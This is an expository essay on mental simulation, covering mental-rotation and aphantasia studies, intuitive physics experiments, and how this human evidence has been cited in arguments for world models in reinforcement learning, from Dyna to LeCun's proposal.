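Here *φ* extracts the physical state from what the person sees, *τ* moves that state forward in time, and *φ*⁻¹ draws the result. The drawing is optional, since someone judging a tilted R could work out from *X* which side the bowl is on without it.

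Kosslyn's computer program rotated images on the display. In Balaban and Ullman's account, rotation happens before anything reaches a display, which is closer to Hinton's theory.

In Harvard Gazette's *‘Imagination’* (2026), Ullman adds that people fill in visual details only when they need them. Someone who imagines a strawberry may say it was red because they know strawberries are red, even if they hadn't yet coloured it in. Ullman also describes asking people how many windows their house has. Most say they look around an imagined house and count the windows. Aphantasic people pause and then answer too, although they see no image. He concludes that seeing images misleads the rest of us into thinking we use them to count.

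Even if aphantasic people can do a task without imagery, imagery may still be useful to the people who use it, just as fingers can be useful to people who add on them even though others add in their heads. Aphantasic people may count windows from a remembered list of rooms, while other people count them in a mental image.

Kay and colleagues' results also fit the proposal poorly. If aphantasic people run the same simulation as everyone else and skip only the drawing, they should use much the same method and be about as fast, or even faster. Instead they were slower, more accurate and more likely to report analytic strategies. Balaban and Ullman could reply that the comparison group was describing the drawings rather than the underlying simulation. This may be true, but then the reported strategies aren't evidence that the two groups simulate in the same way.

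### Does simulation need fine detail?

In *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, Luo, Gao and Deng (2025) argue that simulation and visual experience aren't so separate. Balaban and Ullman link physics to the brain's *dorsal stream*, which runs towards the parietal lobes and handles space and action. They link graphics to the *ventral stream*, which runs along the underside of the brain and helps people recognise objects. Luo and colleagues point out that these pathways exchange information. For instance, researchers have decoded the identity of a visible object from activity in parietal and prefrontal areas, so areas that supposedly handle space also contain information about what things are.

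On one account, people simulate using a detailed record that the brain keeps of how the parts and properties of a scene relate to one another. Another process checks whether the record is reliable and passes on a pointer to the visual details, which the brain then decodes into a conscious image. People with aphantasia would have the record and the check but not the decoding, so they could still mentally rotate objects.

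Luo and colleagues support this with a 2025 study by Kutsche and colleagues of 12 people who lost their imagery after brain damage. In every case, the damage affected areas functionally connected to the left fusiform gyrus, meaning areas whose activity normally rises and falls with it. Other research has linked this gyrus, on the underside of the brain, to visual imagery. Kutsche and colleagues found no significant damage in the prefrontal cortex. Luo and colleagues, who locate the checking process there, infer that checking survived and decoding failed.

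But this evidence fits Balaban and Ullman's account at least as well. The fusiform gyrus belongs to the ventral stream, where they would expect damage that breaks rendering. Researchers also can't tell from the locations of the injuries what the patients' remaining simulations contained, or whether they needed fine detail. To show that simulations need fine detail, researchers would have to find that people with less perceptual detail make worse predictions about how objects move.

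Luo and colleagues also use "fine-grained" for more than one kind of detail. Rotating a cube figure requires precise information about its shape, since one misplaced arm could turn it into its mirror image, but it doesn't require colour, shading or texture. Balaban and Ullman could accept that the physical simulation contains detailed geometry and still deny that it contains everything a person would see. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rendering may not contribute directly to spatial reasoning, so the two sides disagree less than the argument about streams suggests.

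### What would the images be for?

If people can simulate without visual imagery, it is puzzling that most of them produce so much of it. In *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, a letter published in February 2026, Zeman, Digard and colleagues doubt that such an elaborate process has no function. They accept that the distinction between physics and graphics is useful, but propose that rendering images mainly helps people to remember and share experiences.

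Zeman and colleagues cite several differences between people with and without aphantasia. Many aphantasic people remember important events in their lives as facts and can't relive them. On average, aphantasic people become less absorbed in fiction, respond with less empathy to spoken or written accounts of other people's misfortunes and recognise emotions more slowly. Aphantasia is also associated with autism and with difficulty identifying one's own feelings. They emphasise that there are many exceptions, including successful artists with aphantasia.

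These associations don't establish what images are for. Some come from questionnaires, and whatever causes aphantasia might also affect memory or emotion directly. A reply in the same issue, *Emotion may indirectly link rendering and social reasoning* (2026), suggests that images may affect social thinking through emotion. Picturing a friend falling down the stairs might make someone wince, and the feeling might affect how they treat the friend. Either way, images could matter a great deal in remembering a holiday or comforting a friend while adding nothing to a judgement about two cube figures.

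### If people can rotate without images

The results from people with aphantasia count against the claim that people need conscious visual images to solve mental rotation tasks. They also weaken response times as evidence of imagery. If response times also rise linearly with the angle of rotation in people who report no images, researchers can't conclude from that pattern alone that someone is looking at an image.

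Aphantasic people are weaker evidence against the claim that people think by simulation, because Craik never required the model to appear in consciousness. If they mentally turn an object through intermediate orientations, then simulation can run without a visible image, as Balaban and Ullman suggest. If they instead compare the object's parts, and their response times still increase with the angle of rotation, then that increase isn't reliable evidence of simulation, even in people who say they see the object turn.

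Repeating Cooper's interrupted rotations with aphantasic people would better distinguish these possibilities. If they too were fastest when the shape appeared at the expected angle, they would probably be rotating it rather than comparing parts.

People with imagery might still use their images. Showing that the images play no part would require evidence that people with and without imagery rotate objects in the same way, with similar slopes, errors and interference from other tasks. Kay and colleagues' results don't fit this very well, though strategy reports are weak evidence. In *Computational Modeling of Mental Rotation in Aphantasia*, a project with Ullman at Harvard, Wang is using the classic task to test whether a lack of imagery changes how people compare the objects or only what the comparison feels like.

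## Do people also simulate physical events?

When someone imagines a cube figure turning, the figure keeps its shape and touches nothing, and the angle of rotation determines its final position. Most everyday predictions are harder. To judge whether a stack of plates will topple, a person has to allow for how the plates press on one another, for weights they can't see and for positions they can see only roughly. So people might rotate shapes by running a mental model but predict physical events in some other way.

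The transition model for a rotation only has to add a few degrees to an angle, but the next state of a falling stack depends on the position, speed and weight of every plate, and on which plates are touching. To show that people simulate such events, experimenters need evidence that people work out these interactions by moving a model forward in time, through states like those of the real event. They also have to rule out that people use a rule of thumb, such as "tall towers fall", or make the imagined event turn out as they already expect, as Pylyshyn thought they do with a falling ball.

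### Gears that turn together

Daniel Schwartz and John Black added one interaction to the rotation task in *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning* (1996). People saw two touching gears of different sizes, with a mark on each, and had to say whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inward. The rims of interlocking gears move at the same speed, so the marks meet if

*r*₁*θ*₁ = *r*₂*θ*₂,

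where *r* is a gear's radius and *θ* the angle between its mark and the point of contact. A mark 80 degrees away on a gear with a 3-centimetre radius will meet a mark 40 degrees away on a gear with a 6-centimetre radius.

*Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reports that response times were proportional to the angle the gears had to turn. People can also solve the problem by comparing the two distances along the rims. When Schwartz and Black taught people to do this, or showed them a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture, response times were no longer proportional to the angle. The pattern therefore came from the method people used rather than from the gears.

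These results show that people can coordinate two imagined objects that turn at different speeds. But the task still requires only geometry, because anyone who knows the sizes of the gears can calculate one gear's position from the other's without considering force or weight.

### Tilting a glass

Another of Schwartz's tasks does involve gravity. Two glasses have the same height and the same water level, but one is wider. Which has to tilt further before the water pours out? For a glass that is at least half full, the water reaches the rim when

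tan *θ* = (*H* − *h*)/*r*,

where *H* is the height of the glass, *h* the water level and *r* the radius. If both glasses are 10 centimetres tall and hold 7 centimetres of water, one with a radius of 3 centimetres pours at 45 degrees and one with a radius of 2 centimetres at about 56. The narrow glass has to tilt further.

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2015) report that 19 of the 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses got this wrong. But Hegarty reports that people were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would start to pour. Their tilts were not systematically related to the answers they gave from explicit knowledge.

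People tilted the glass further when they imagined it held molasses, and said they were allowing for how slowly the molasses would respond. Their method therefore took account of more than how the glass looked. It also doesn't seem to have depended on an accurate mental picture, because almost all of them adjusted the tilt when they opened their eyes after choosing it.

A similar split appears with falling objects. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a study of a sphere falling off a raised surface. The time the sphere takes to land depends on the height of the surface and not on the sphere's sideways speed. People who could imagine the fall based their estimates on height alone, while people who worked from a static version were also influenced by the sideways speed.

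Pylyshyn could say that people have tacit knowledge of pouring and falling. Hegarty accepts that they may, but argues that they can use that knowledge only by simulating. If so, simulation gives them an answer they couldn't reach otherwise, which is what Craik's theory requires. But the glass task may not show simulation, because people have poured thousands of drinks and their hands may repeat a familiar movement without their working out what the water would do.

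### One pulley at a time

In 1992 Hegarty tested systems with more parts. People looked at diagrams of ropes and pulleys and judged whether statements about them were true, for example that the lower pulley would turn clockwise when someone pulled the free end of the rope. In a real system, all the parts move at once. If people imagined the whole system moving and then looked at the relevant pulley, they should have been about equally fast for every pulley.

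Instead, they were slower for the middle pulley than for the upper one, which is nearer the pulled end, and slowest for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and at parts earlier in the causal chain, but not at later parts. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, adds that people look over the general layout before following the chain.

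In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty attributes this piecemeal method to the limits of working memory. Hegarty wrote a program that works through a system of two pulleys one link at a time, in 12 cycles. The program can use a part only if its activation is at least 0.5, and all the parts share a fixed total of activation. With seven parts in memory, a total of 3 gives each about 0.43, which is too little, while a total of 4 gives each about 0.57. The program therefore stopped partway along the chain with a total of 3 and finished with a total of 4. People with low spatial ability similarly make most of their errors on the later parts. But the program could also finish with a total of 3 if it deleted parts it no longer needed from memory, so people who do well may have more memory or may just manage it better.

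The pulley results are evidence that people don't picture the whole system moving at once. They also raise a problem for the idea of simulation, because someone who has worked out how the upper pulley moves but not the lower one is in a mental state that matches no state of the real system, where both are already turning. So the chain as a whole isn't an analog process, although each link might be. Hegarty suggests that people imagine the movement at each link, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the gears. The pulley times alone would look much the same if people reasoned in words, such as "the rope goes down, so this pulley turns, so that rope goes up." Verbal reasoning is less likely, though, because remembering visual and spatial information interfered with the pulley problems more than remembering words did.

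### When people switch to a rule

In a second study from 1996, Schwartz and Black looked at how people solve problems such as which way the last of five gears in a row turns if the first turns clockwise. People began by imagining the gears one at a time, often imitating the movements with their hands. After some practice, they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, so the first and last gears turn the same way if the number of gears is odd.

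Davies (2002), summarizing the study, says that people then answered faster and stopped gesturing. Hegarty adds that success on gear problems, unlike success on pulley problems, is somewhat related to verbal ability, as one would expect if people solve gear problems with a rule they can put into words.

Schwartz and Black concluded that people simulate when a situation is new to them or when the rules they know don't cover it. For example, the rule for a row of gears doesn't cover three gears that all touch one another, but someone who tried to imagine them turning might discover that they jam. On this account, simulation is partly a way to find rules, so a person who predicts an event correctly may be using a rule they learned from an earlier simulation.

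### A physics engine in the head

Unlike gears and pulleys, which move in only one way, blocks in a falling tower can slide, tip and knock into one another. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict such events with an "intuitive physics engine", like the software that moves objects in a video game.

1. It estimates where each block is, with some random error, because people can't see exact positions. The best-fitting error had a standard deviation of 20% of the length of a block's shorter side. The model also adds a small random force, about as strong as a light tap.

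2. It runs a physics simulator from that starting point. The simulator applies simple rules for gravity, friction and collisions over many short intervals. The model then goes back to the first step, draws new errors and runs the simulator again.

3. It combines the runs into an answer. For the question "Will this tower fall?", the answer is the average proportion of blocks that fell,

*p* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)/*n*,

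where *f*ᵢ is the proportion that fell in run *i* and *n* is the number of runs.

A tower of three cubes illustrates the effect of the errors. Cube A is at the bottom, B is in the middle and C is on top. Each cube is 10 centimetres wide, and the centres of B and C are each 3 centimetres to the right of the centre of the cube below. A cube, or a pair of cubes, tips over if its centre of mass is more than 5 centimetres to the side of the centre of the cube below. The combined centre of mass of B and C is 4.5 centimetres to the right of A's centre, so the real tower barely stays up.

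Now suppose a person misjudges each position by about 2 centimetres. Five runs might go like this, with all distances in centimetres:

| Run | Estimated centres of A, B, C | B and C beyond A | C beyond B | Proportion fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 3.5, 5.0 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5, 4.0, 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1.0, 7.5 | 3.75 | 6.5 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2.0, 2.5, 6.0 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0 |
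| 5 | −1.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 2/3 |

The average is one third, and thousands of runs would give around 30%. The model therefore rates this tower as rather unsafe even though it stands, and people tend to do the same. A simulation with the exact positions would give zero.

### How well does the engine match people?

In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers of ten blocks on a scale from 1 to 7, six times each. Their average ratings correlated with the model's answers at 0.92. Without the random errors and forces, the correlation fell to 0.64. People were right about only 66% of the towers, so the model predicted many of their mistakes too. One delicately balanced tower looked certain to fall but stood. Both people and the model rated it among the least stable.

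Battaglia and colleagues then kept most of the model's settings and asked people different questions. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, the model's correlation with people's judgements of whether a tower would fall was 0.80, against 0.63 for a version that ignored weight. In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.89 when they didn't know the direction of the bump and 0.86 when they did.

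These later experiments are more convincing than the first, because the researchers had already fixed the size of the errors. They also tried to predict the ratings from simple features of the towers, such as the blocks' heights and positions, but this consistently worked less well. This is evidence against people using those particular features, though they could still be using some other shortcut.

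The model needs only a few runs. An average of *n* runs varies less as *n* grows, so the researchers estimated *n* from how much each person's ratings of the same tower varied, and got roughly three to seven. This estimate assumes that all the variation comes from the simulations. If people also used the rating scale carelessly, the true number would be higher.

The experiments don't show that people simulate events forward in time. The answers in the table above came from checking whether each centre of mass had support, without simulating a fall. With the same errors in the positions, that check and a full simulator would give nearly the same ratings. Davis and Marcus make this criticism of the whole approach. Hegarty, Schwartz and Black used response times, eye movements and interference between tasks, whereas the newer studies relied almost entirely on people's answers, which several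 mechanisms could produce.

### Davis and Marcus's objections

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate physical events, but think simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about the physical world. One reason is that people make large, systematic errors. Many people, including physics students, expect a ball that rolls out of a spiral tube to keep curving. Random errors in judging the ball's position might shift the imagined path left or right, but they wouldn't bend it the same way every time. People also make basic mistakes about balance beams, even though a beam resting on a support is a kind of tower.

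Supporters of simulation usually reply that such errors largely disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of sketches, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In a 2013 study, people often drew a badly wrong path for a pendulum bob after its string was cut, but they were much more accurate when placing a bucket to catch it. Davis and Marcus cite the same study against the simulation theory. If people use correct physics for the bucket but not for the drawing, they argue, the theory can't make general predictions until someone specifies which problems people solve with correct physics. They are right, but the results suggest a partial answer, that people simulate when they have to act on a moving object.

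A second objection is that rules are often easier to use than simulations. If someone puts several objects in a closed box and shakes it, people know the objects are still inside without tracking the collisions. Each extra object would make a simulation harder without complicating the rule that things stay in closed containers. People can also tell that an eel will stay in a closed tank even if they don't know how eels swim, which they would need to know to simulate its movement.

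In another 2013 study, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. Their predictions mostly fitted a simulation with random errors. But when the layout forced the ball to pass one target before the other, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

Battaglia and colleagues acknowledged that people may use rules of thumb when a simulation would require too much time and precision. Later models include this possibility. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes one called Integration of Simulation and Rules, in which people save effort by using rules for the parts of a problem that rules can solve. This account is probably more accurate than one based on either method alone, and it agrees with what Schwartz and Black found with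 gears. But a theory that allows both methods can fit almost any result unless it predicts when people will switch between them.

Davis and Marcus also argue that some apparent simulations come after the reasoning. They discuss a groom who imagines his bride's horrified face and decides against a risqué toast. To picture that face, he must already have worked out that she would be horrified.

In 2020, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported a conjunction fallacy in physical reasoning, in which people judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is especially hard to explain with a mental physics engine. Counting outcomes over a single set of simulations could never produce the fallacy, because every simulation that contains both events also contains each of them. Bass and colleagues replied in 2021 that people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant.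 Different questions can then lead to different simulations, whose answers needn't agree.

### How many objects can people move at once?

A tower of ten blocks is a hard case for this reply. When one block shifts, the forces on the others change, so a physics engine has to simulate all ten together. Davis and Marcus pointed out that simulating everything together conflicts with Hegarty's finding that people work out how a machine moves one part at a time.

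Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman, who also proposed the division between physics and graphics, directly measured the limit on how many moving objects people can imagine at once in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025). In nine experiments, 313 people watched one or two bouncing balls until they vanished, imagined them continuing to move, and indicated when each ball would have reached a set point, such as the ground.

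If people move both balls at once, a ball that needs *t*₂ seconds to land should take them *t*₂ seconds. If they finish the first ball before starting the second, then in the simplest case

*T*₂ = *t*₁ + *t*₂.

If two balls land after 1 second and 1.4 seconds, people who simulate both at once should give their second response at 1.4 seconds, while people who simulate one at a time should give it at 2.4 seconds. People were accurate with one ball. With two, a model that simulates one ball at a time fitted their responses best.

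The researchers had expected a limit of three or four, about what people can track when the objects are visible. *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that people did far better when the balls stayed in view, and that offering them money for correct answers made no difference. Further experiments ruled out difficulty in making two responses as the cause. Very strong cues that the balls belonged together reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

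This fits Hegarty's pulley findings well and makes it hard to believe that people literally simulate all ten blocks in a tower. However, the task demanded exact timing, and someone can judge that a tower will fall without knowing when each block will land. People might treat the upper half of a tower as a single object, or simulate only the first moment of tipping. Either would be a much smaller simulation than the one Battaglia and colleagues ran.

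### Simulating only what comes next

If people leave most of a scene out of their simulation, they need some way to decide what to keep. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people decide while they simulate. Simulating everything first to see which objects mattered would take more effort than it saved.

In one task, people see a ball about to drop through an array of obstacles and predict where it will land. The model begins with only the ball and the floor. It moves the ball a short way, checks the scene just ahead, adds any obstacle the ball is about to hit, and then moves the ball again. The longer an obstacle has gone unused, the more likely the model is to remove it from memory.

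Chen and colleagues also applied the model to mazes, using data from earlier experiments. In two of these, the walls were invisible until people moved the mouse over them, so the mouse movements showed what people looked at while planning. The model's predictions correlated with how often people uncovered each wall at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model that picks the most useful set of walls for the plan. In a test of people's memory for the walls, the two models had similar correlations, at 0.95 and 0.93.

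This partly answers the objection that simulation is too demanding, since the model needs to simulate only a few objects at a time. The model can do this because the scene stays visible and objects affect one another only when they are close. This approach would help less with the shaken box, where nearly everything is about to hit something, or with a scene people have to imagine from a description.

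People seem to simplify the objects too. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) finds that people predict collisions too early for shapes with hollows, as if they had filled the hollows in. Game engines often do the same, using a rough outline to detect collisions and a detailed one for display. Random error wouldn't produce this difference between hollow and bulging shapes, so the difference is more specific evidence for a simplified model than a good overall fit would be.

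None of these studies observed the intermediate states of a physical prediction. The central question of *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* is whether the brain updates an object's state repeatedly over short intervals or goes straight from what it sees to a good-enough answer. Brain scans offer some support for simulation. At a 2026 symposium of the Vision Sciences Society, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, R. T. Pramod presented evidence that a network of frontal and parietal areas carries information about objects' weight, their stability and what will happen to them next. But a brain area could carry information about the outcome of a fall even if the person had predicted it with a rule instead of simulating the fall.

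## How has the human evidence been used to argue for world models in AI?

Since at least 1981, AI researchers have argued that machines should plan with internal models because people and animals do. For evidence they have mostly cited Craik's book and experiments on rats in mazes, and later some brain studies. They have made little use of the experiments on mental rotation and image scanning, in which psychologists tried hardest to detect a simulation as it happened. One exception is Jessica Hamrick's formal comparison of mental simulation and learned models.

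### A simulated animal in a maze

In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (1981), Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton quoted Craik's passage about a "small-scale model" and tried to turn the idea into a working program. Barto and Sutton, then at the University of Massachusetts, were among the founders of modern *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. They noted that the idea was older than Craik and that theorists in philosophy, biology, AI and psychology held some version of it, but they drew their evidence from studies of rats.

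One of their examples was a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik. The rats knew three paths to a goal box and preferred the shortest, then the middle one. The experimenters placed a block that closed both of these paths. Rats that ran into it on the short path mostly took the longest path next, without trying the middle one. They seem to have worked out that the middle path was closed too, although they had never met an obstacle on it.

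Barto and Sutton simulated a simpler test. A rat explores a T-shaped maze with a red box at the right-hand end and a green box at the left, and finds no food in either. The experimenters carry the boxes to another room, feed the rat in the red one and give it an electric shock in the green one. When they put the rat back at the start of the maze, it will probably turn right, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so. To do this, it has to combine "turning right leads to the red box" with "the red box has food".

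The program learned these facts as connections in a small network, one from "right" to "red" and one from "red" to "reward". During the test it tentatively selected a direction, and the network predicted what would follow. When it selected "right", the network predicted red and then reward, which made the program more likely to select "right" next time. The simulated animal moved only after several selections in the same direction, so it could try out directions internally first. Of 200 animals, 141 entered the red region first. Some animals might have picked up a habit from whatever they were doing when the reward arrived, so Barto and Sutton erased any such habits in another 100, and just over 70% of those still chose red.

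This is about the simplest possible case of Craik's idea. The network had separate inputs for red and green, so it never had to learn how to recognise a place. The report cites Craik, Tolman and Jean Piaget but not Shepard, Kosslyn, Paivio or Pylyshyn, although the imagery debate was then very active. That choice was sensible because the maze experiments show animals learning about their surroundings without reward and using the knowledge later, as the program had to do, whereas rotating cube figures doesn't require people to learn about their surroundings.

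Sutton and Pinette (1985), in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, also cited Craik and the maze experiments, but no imagery experiments. Their network explored a larger maze for 100 circuits without reward. Once they added a reward, it reached optimal or nearly optimal performance after three circuits in all ten runs. A system without a model was still erratic after 100 circuits, even with the settings that suited it best.

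The network predicted a running total of what lay ahead,

*z* = *x*₀ + *γx*₁ + *γ*²*x*₂ + …,

where *x*ₙ records what the system will encounter *n* steps from now, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes distant events count for less. With *γ* at 0.8, as in this experiment, a reward three steps away adds about 0.51 and one ten steps away about 0.11. That is enough for choosing between two routes. But the total doesn't record when anything will happen, so it lacks the ordered intermediate states that Cooper looked for in mental rotation. The network also learned only what tends to follow what, not what follows from each action, so it wasn't yet a transition model.

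### The Dyna loop

In 1990 Sutton introduced *Dyna*, a design in which an agent learns from both real and imagined experience. By then the psychology had gone. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1991) cites work on control, learning and planning, but neither Craik nor any imagery experiment. A Dyna agent repeats this loop:

1. It takes an action *a* in its current state *x* and observes the reward *r* and the next state *y*.

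2. It updates its world model to predict *y* and *r* for that state and action.

3. It revises its estimate of how good the action was.

4. It picks a state and an action, gets the result from the model instead of the world, and revises its estimates in the same way. It does this *k* times, then returns to the first step.

In a version called Dyna-Q, the agent revises its estimate *Q*(*x*, *a*) by the rule

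*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*y*, *b*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)],

where *β* sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and max *Q*(*y*, *b*) is the estimate for the best action *b* in the next state.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from A to B to C to a goal, where it gets a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9. On the first trip, only the step from C to the goal gains value. Without imagined experience, the step from B becomes worth 0.9 on the second trip, and the step from A becomes worth 0.81 on the third. If the agent instead imagines the step from B and then the step from A after the first trip, it has all three values before the second trip.

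Sutton tested a slightly different version in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. An agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent that used them already knew what to do across a large part of the maze.

The agent can imagine steps through the maze in any order, such as one from B, then one from A, then one from a far corner. It uses a model to predict what would happen, as Craik proposed. A person who imagines a letter turning, however, seems to go through its orientations in order. So a system can benefit from a model without running it in the way that the rotation experiments suggest people do.

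A model can also be out of date. When Sutton blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, the Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 more steps, but the original version stayed stuck. When Sutton opened a shortcut instead, only an agent with a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently found it. The other agents didn't search for a better route because their old one still worked.

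### Agents that practise in their own predictions

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) returned to psychology to support the claim that animals and people learn models and simulate with them. It cited Tolman's 1948 paper and a 2013 study of *place cells*, cells in a rat's hippocampus that each respond to a particular location. In that study, before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in a sequence that traced a path there. The paper also cited a 2007 study in which patients with damage to the hippocampus could not imagine new experiences. Demis Hassabis, who led the 2007 study and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was a co-author of the 2017 paper, as was Peter Battaglia, one of the researchers behind the mental physics engine. But the brain research the paper cited was about memory and navigation,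 not about rotating or scanning images.

Weber and colleagues' agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. For each possible move, the agent used a learned model to imagine five steps ahead, and another network learned to interpret the predictions. This agent solved 85% of the levels, while a standard agent without a model solved under 60% and a larger standard agent solved 70%. To check that the predictions were responsible, the researchers replaced the model with one that returned the current picture unchanged, and the agent did far worse.

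The agent did about as well with a poor model, in which objects went missing or appeared twice after a few steps. This was apparently because it had learned to ignore the later predictions. A simpler agent that treated the predictions as correct did far worse with the poor model than with the good one.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), trained an agent entirely inside its own model. Their system has three parts, which they trained one after another. The first, V, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, *z*. The second, M, predicts the next list from the current one, the action *a* and a memory *h* of what has happened so far. Its prediction is a probability distribution,

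*P*(*zₜ₊₁* | *zₜ*, *aₜ*, *hₜ*),

because the same action can have several outcomes. The third part, C, is a much smaller network that chooses the action.

In the game Take Cover, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. A predictive model, M, took the place of the game while a controller, C, practised. C chose a move, M predicted what would follow, and C chose again. C then played the real game successfully without having practised in it.

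An agent trained in a "dream" generated by a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by standing where the imagined fireballs never land. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, reduced this problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that exploiting a particular mistake would work less often. Pylyshyn had raised a related problem about people, who can make an imagined baseball go wherever they like. In both cases, the simulation is informative only if whoever runs it can't choose the outcome.

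*World Models* (2018) uses a human comparison to baseball batters, who have to start their swing before they can see where the ball will end up. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the paper's design to earlier AI research, a controller and model that Schmidhuber described in 1990. The survey credits *World Models* with making "dreaming", or learning from simulated experience, work at scale on images.

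### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued more directly from how people learn in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines need far more practice. LeCun attributes this to the teenager's existing model of how the world behaves, much of it learned in infancy by watching. He cites Craik for the idea that people and animals use world models, and draws on research into when infants begin to expect events such as unsupported objects falling.

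In LeCun's design, one module estimates the current state *s*₀, a world model *f* predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions, and a third module calculates a cost *C* for each state. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest total cost,

*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*_T), where *sₜ₊₁* = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).

Unlike Dyna's scattered steps, this is mental simulation in the full sense, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next.

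LeCun's world model predicts an abstract description of the future rather than a picture, so it can leave out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Balaban and Ullman later proposed, similarly, that people can run simulations without graphics. But LeCun's reason for leaving out details is that predicting all of them is wasteful and often impossible, which would be true even if everyone had vivid mental images.

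### From people to machines

Taken together, these works suggest an argument in four steps:

1. People simulate events with internal models.

2. This helps them act well in situations they haven't met before.

3. Artificial agents should therefore have models to simulate with.

4. Agents should learn these models from experience.

The human evidence supports the first step for some tasks, such as Cooper's interrupted rotations and the pairs of gears. But the rotation experiments show that people manipulate a representation of a shape. Shepard and Metzler's participants never acted on the objects, so their response times are not evidence that people can predict the results of their actions, which an agent needs a model to do. The joystick experiment comes closer to showing this because it linked imagined turning to hand movements, but the effect of direction faded with practice.

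There is less evidence that simulation helps, because most imagery experiments measured how long people took, not whether another method would have worked better. The best evidence comes from the tilted glasses task, where people who imagined pouring did far better than people who didn't. On other tasks, people who had found the rule for a row of gears and pigeons that recognised rotated shapes did well, apparently without simulating. If Schwartz and Black are right that people simulate mainly when they have no suitable rule, then simulation is most useful for new problems, which is all the argument for world models requires.

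The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. A computer can rotate a cube figure by multiplying each cube's position by a 3×3 matrix. For ten cubes, this takes 90 multiplications whether the angle is 20 degrees or 180. People's gradual mental rotation may reflect a limitation of the brain, in which case engineers have no reason to copy it. People cope well with the world and use models, which is a good reason to try building agents with models, but it doesn't show that this is the best design or that people cope well *because* of their models.

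The rotation experiments also can't show that agents should learn their models. The adults tested could already rotate shapes mentally, and Shepard later argued that evolution had given the mind built-in knowledge of how objects move. Battaglia and colleagues' physics engine matched people's judgements even though its physics was programmed in, not learned. The maze experiments are better evidence for learned models because the rats had to learn the layout of the maze. But their choices don't show that they mentally simulated the routes first.

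The rotation experiments give evidence of intermediate states but not of learning, while the maze experiments give evidence only of learning. The place-cell recordings are more useful to the argument than either because they suggest that a rat mentally runs through a learned route before taking it. However, this sequence of place-cell activity might accompany the rat's choice without guiding it.

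### The case from engineering

Engineers can argue for world models without citing human evidence. Barto and Sutton stated in 1981 that a model must be faster, easier or safer to interact with than the world. If a robot needs ten seconds for each attempt at a task, 10,000 attempts take nearly 28 hours and wear out the robot. Attempts simulated in a model take only computing time and can't break anything.

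The Sokoban results support this argument. The agent with a model overtook the others after about 300 million frames, counting those used to train the model, while the standard agent still solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps. The agent with a model also did better on unfamiliar problems. After Weber and colleagues trained both agents on levels with four boxes, it solved 53% of levels with seven boxes, compared with 23% for the standard agent.

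A model can also serve several purposes. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, agents used one trained model for five games with the same maze and ghosts but different rewards. These agents beat the standard agents in all five.

The main drawback of simulation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right and only an 8% chance of getting 50 right. A Sokoban level takes about 50 steps to solve, which helps explain why the agent benefited from imagining a few steps and then looking at the real board again.

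### "The world is its own best model"

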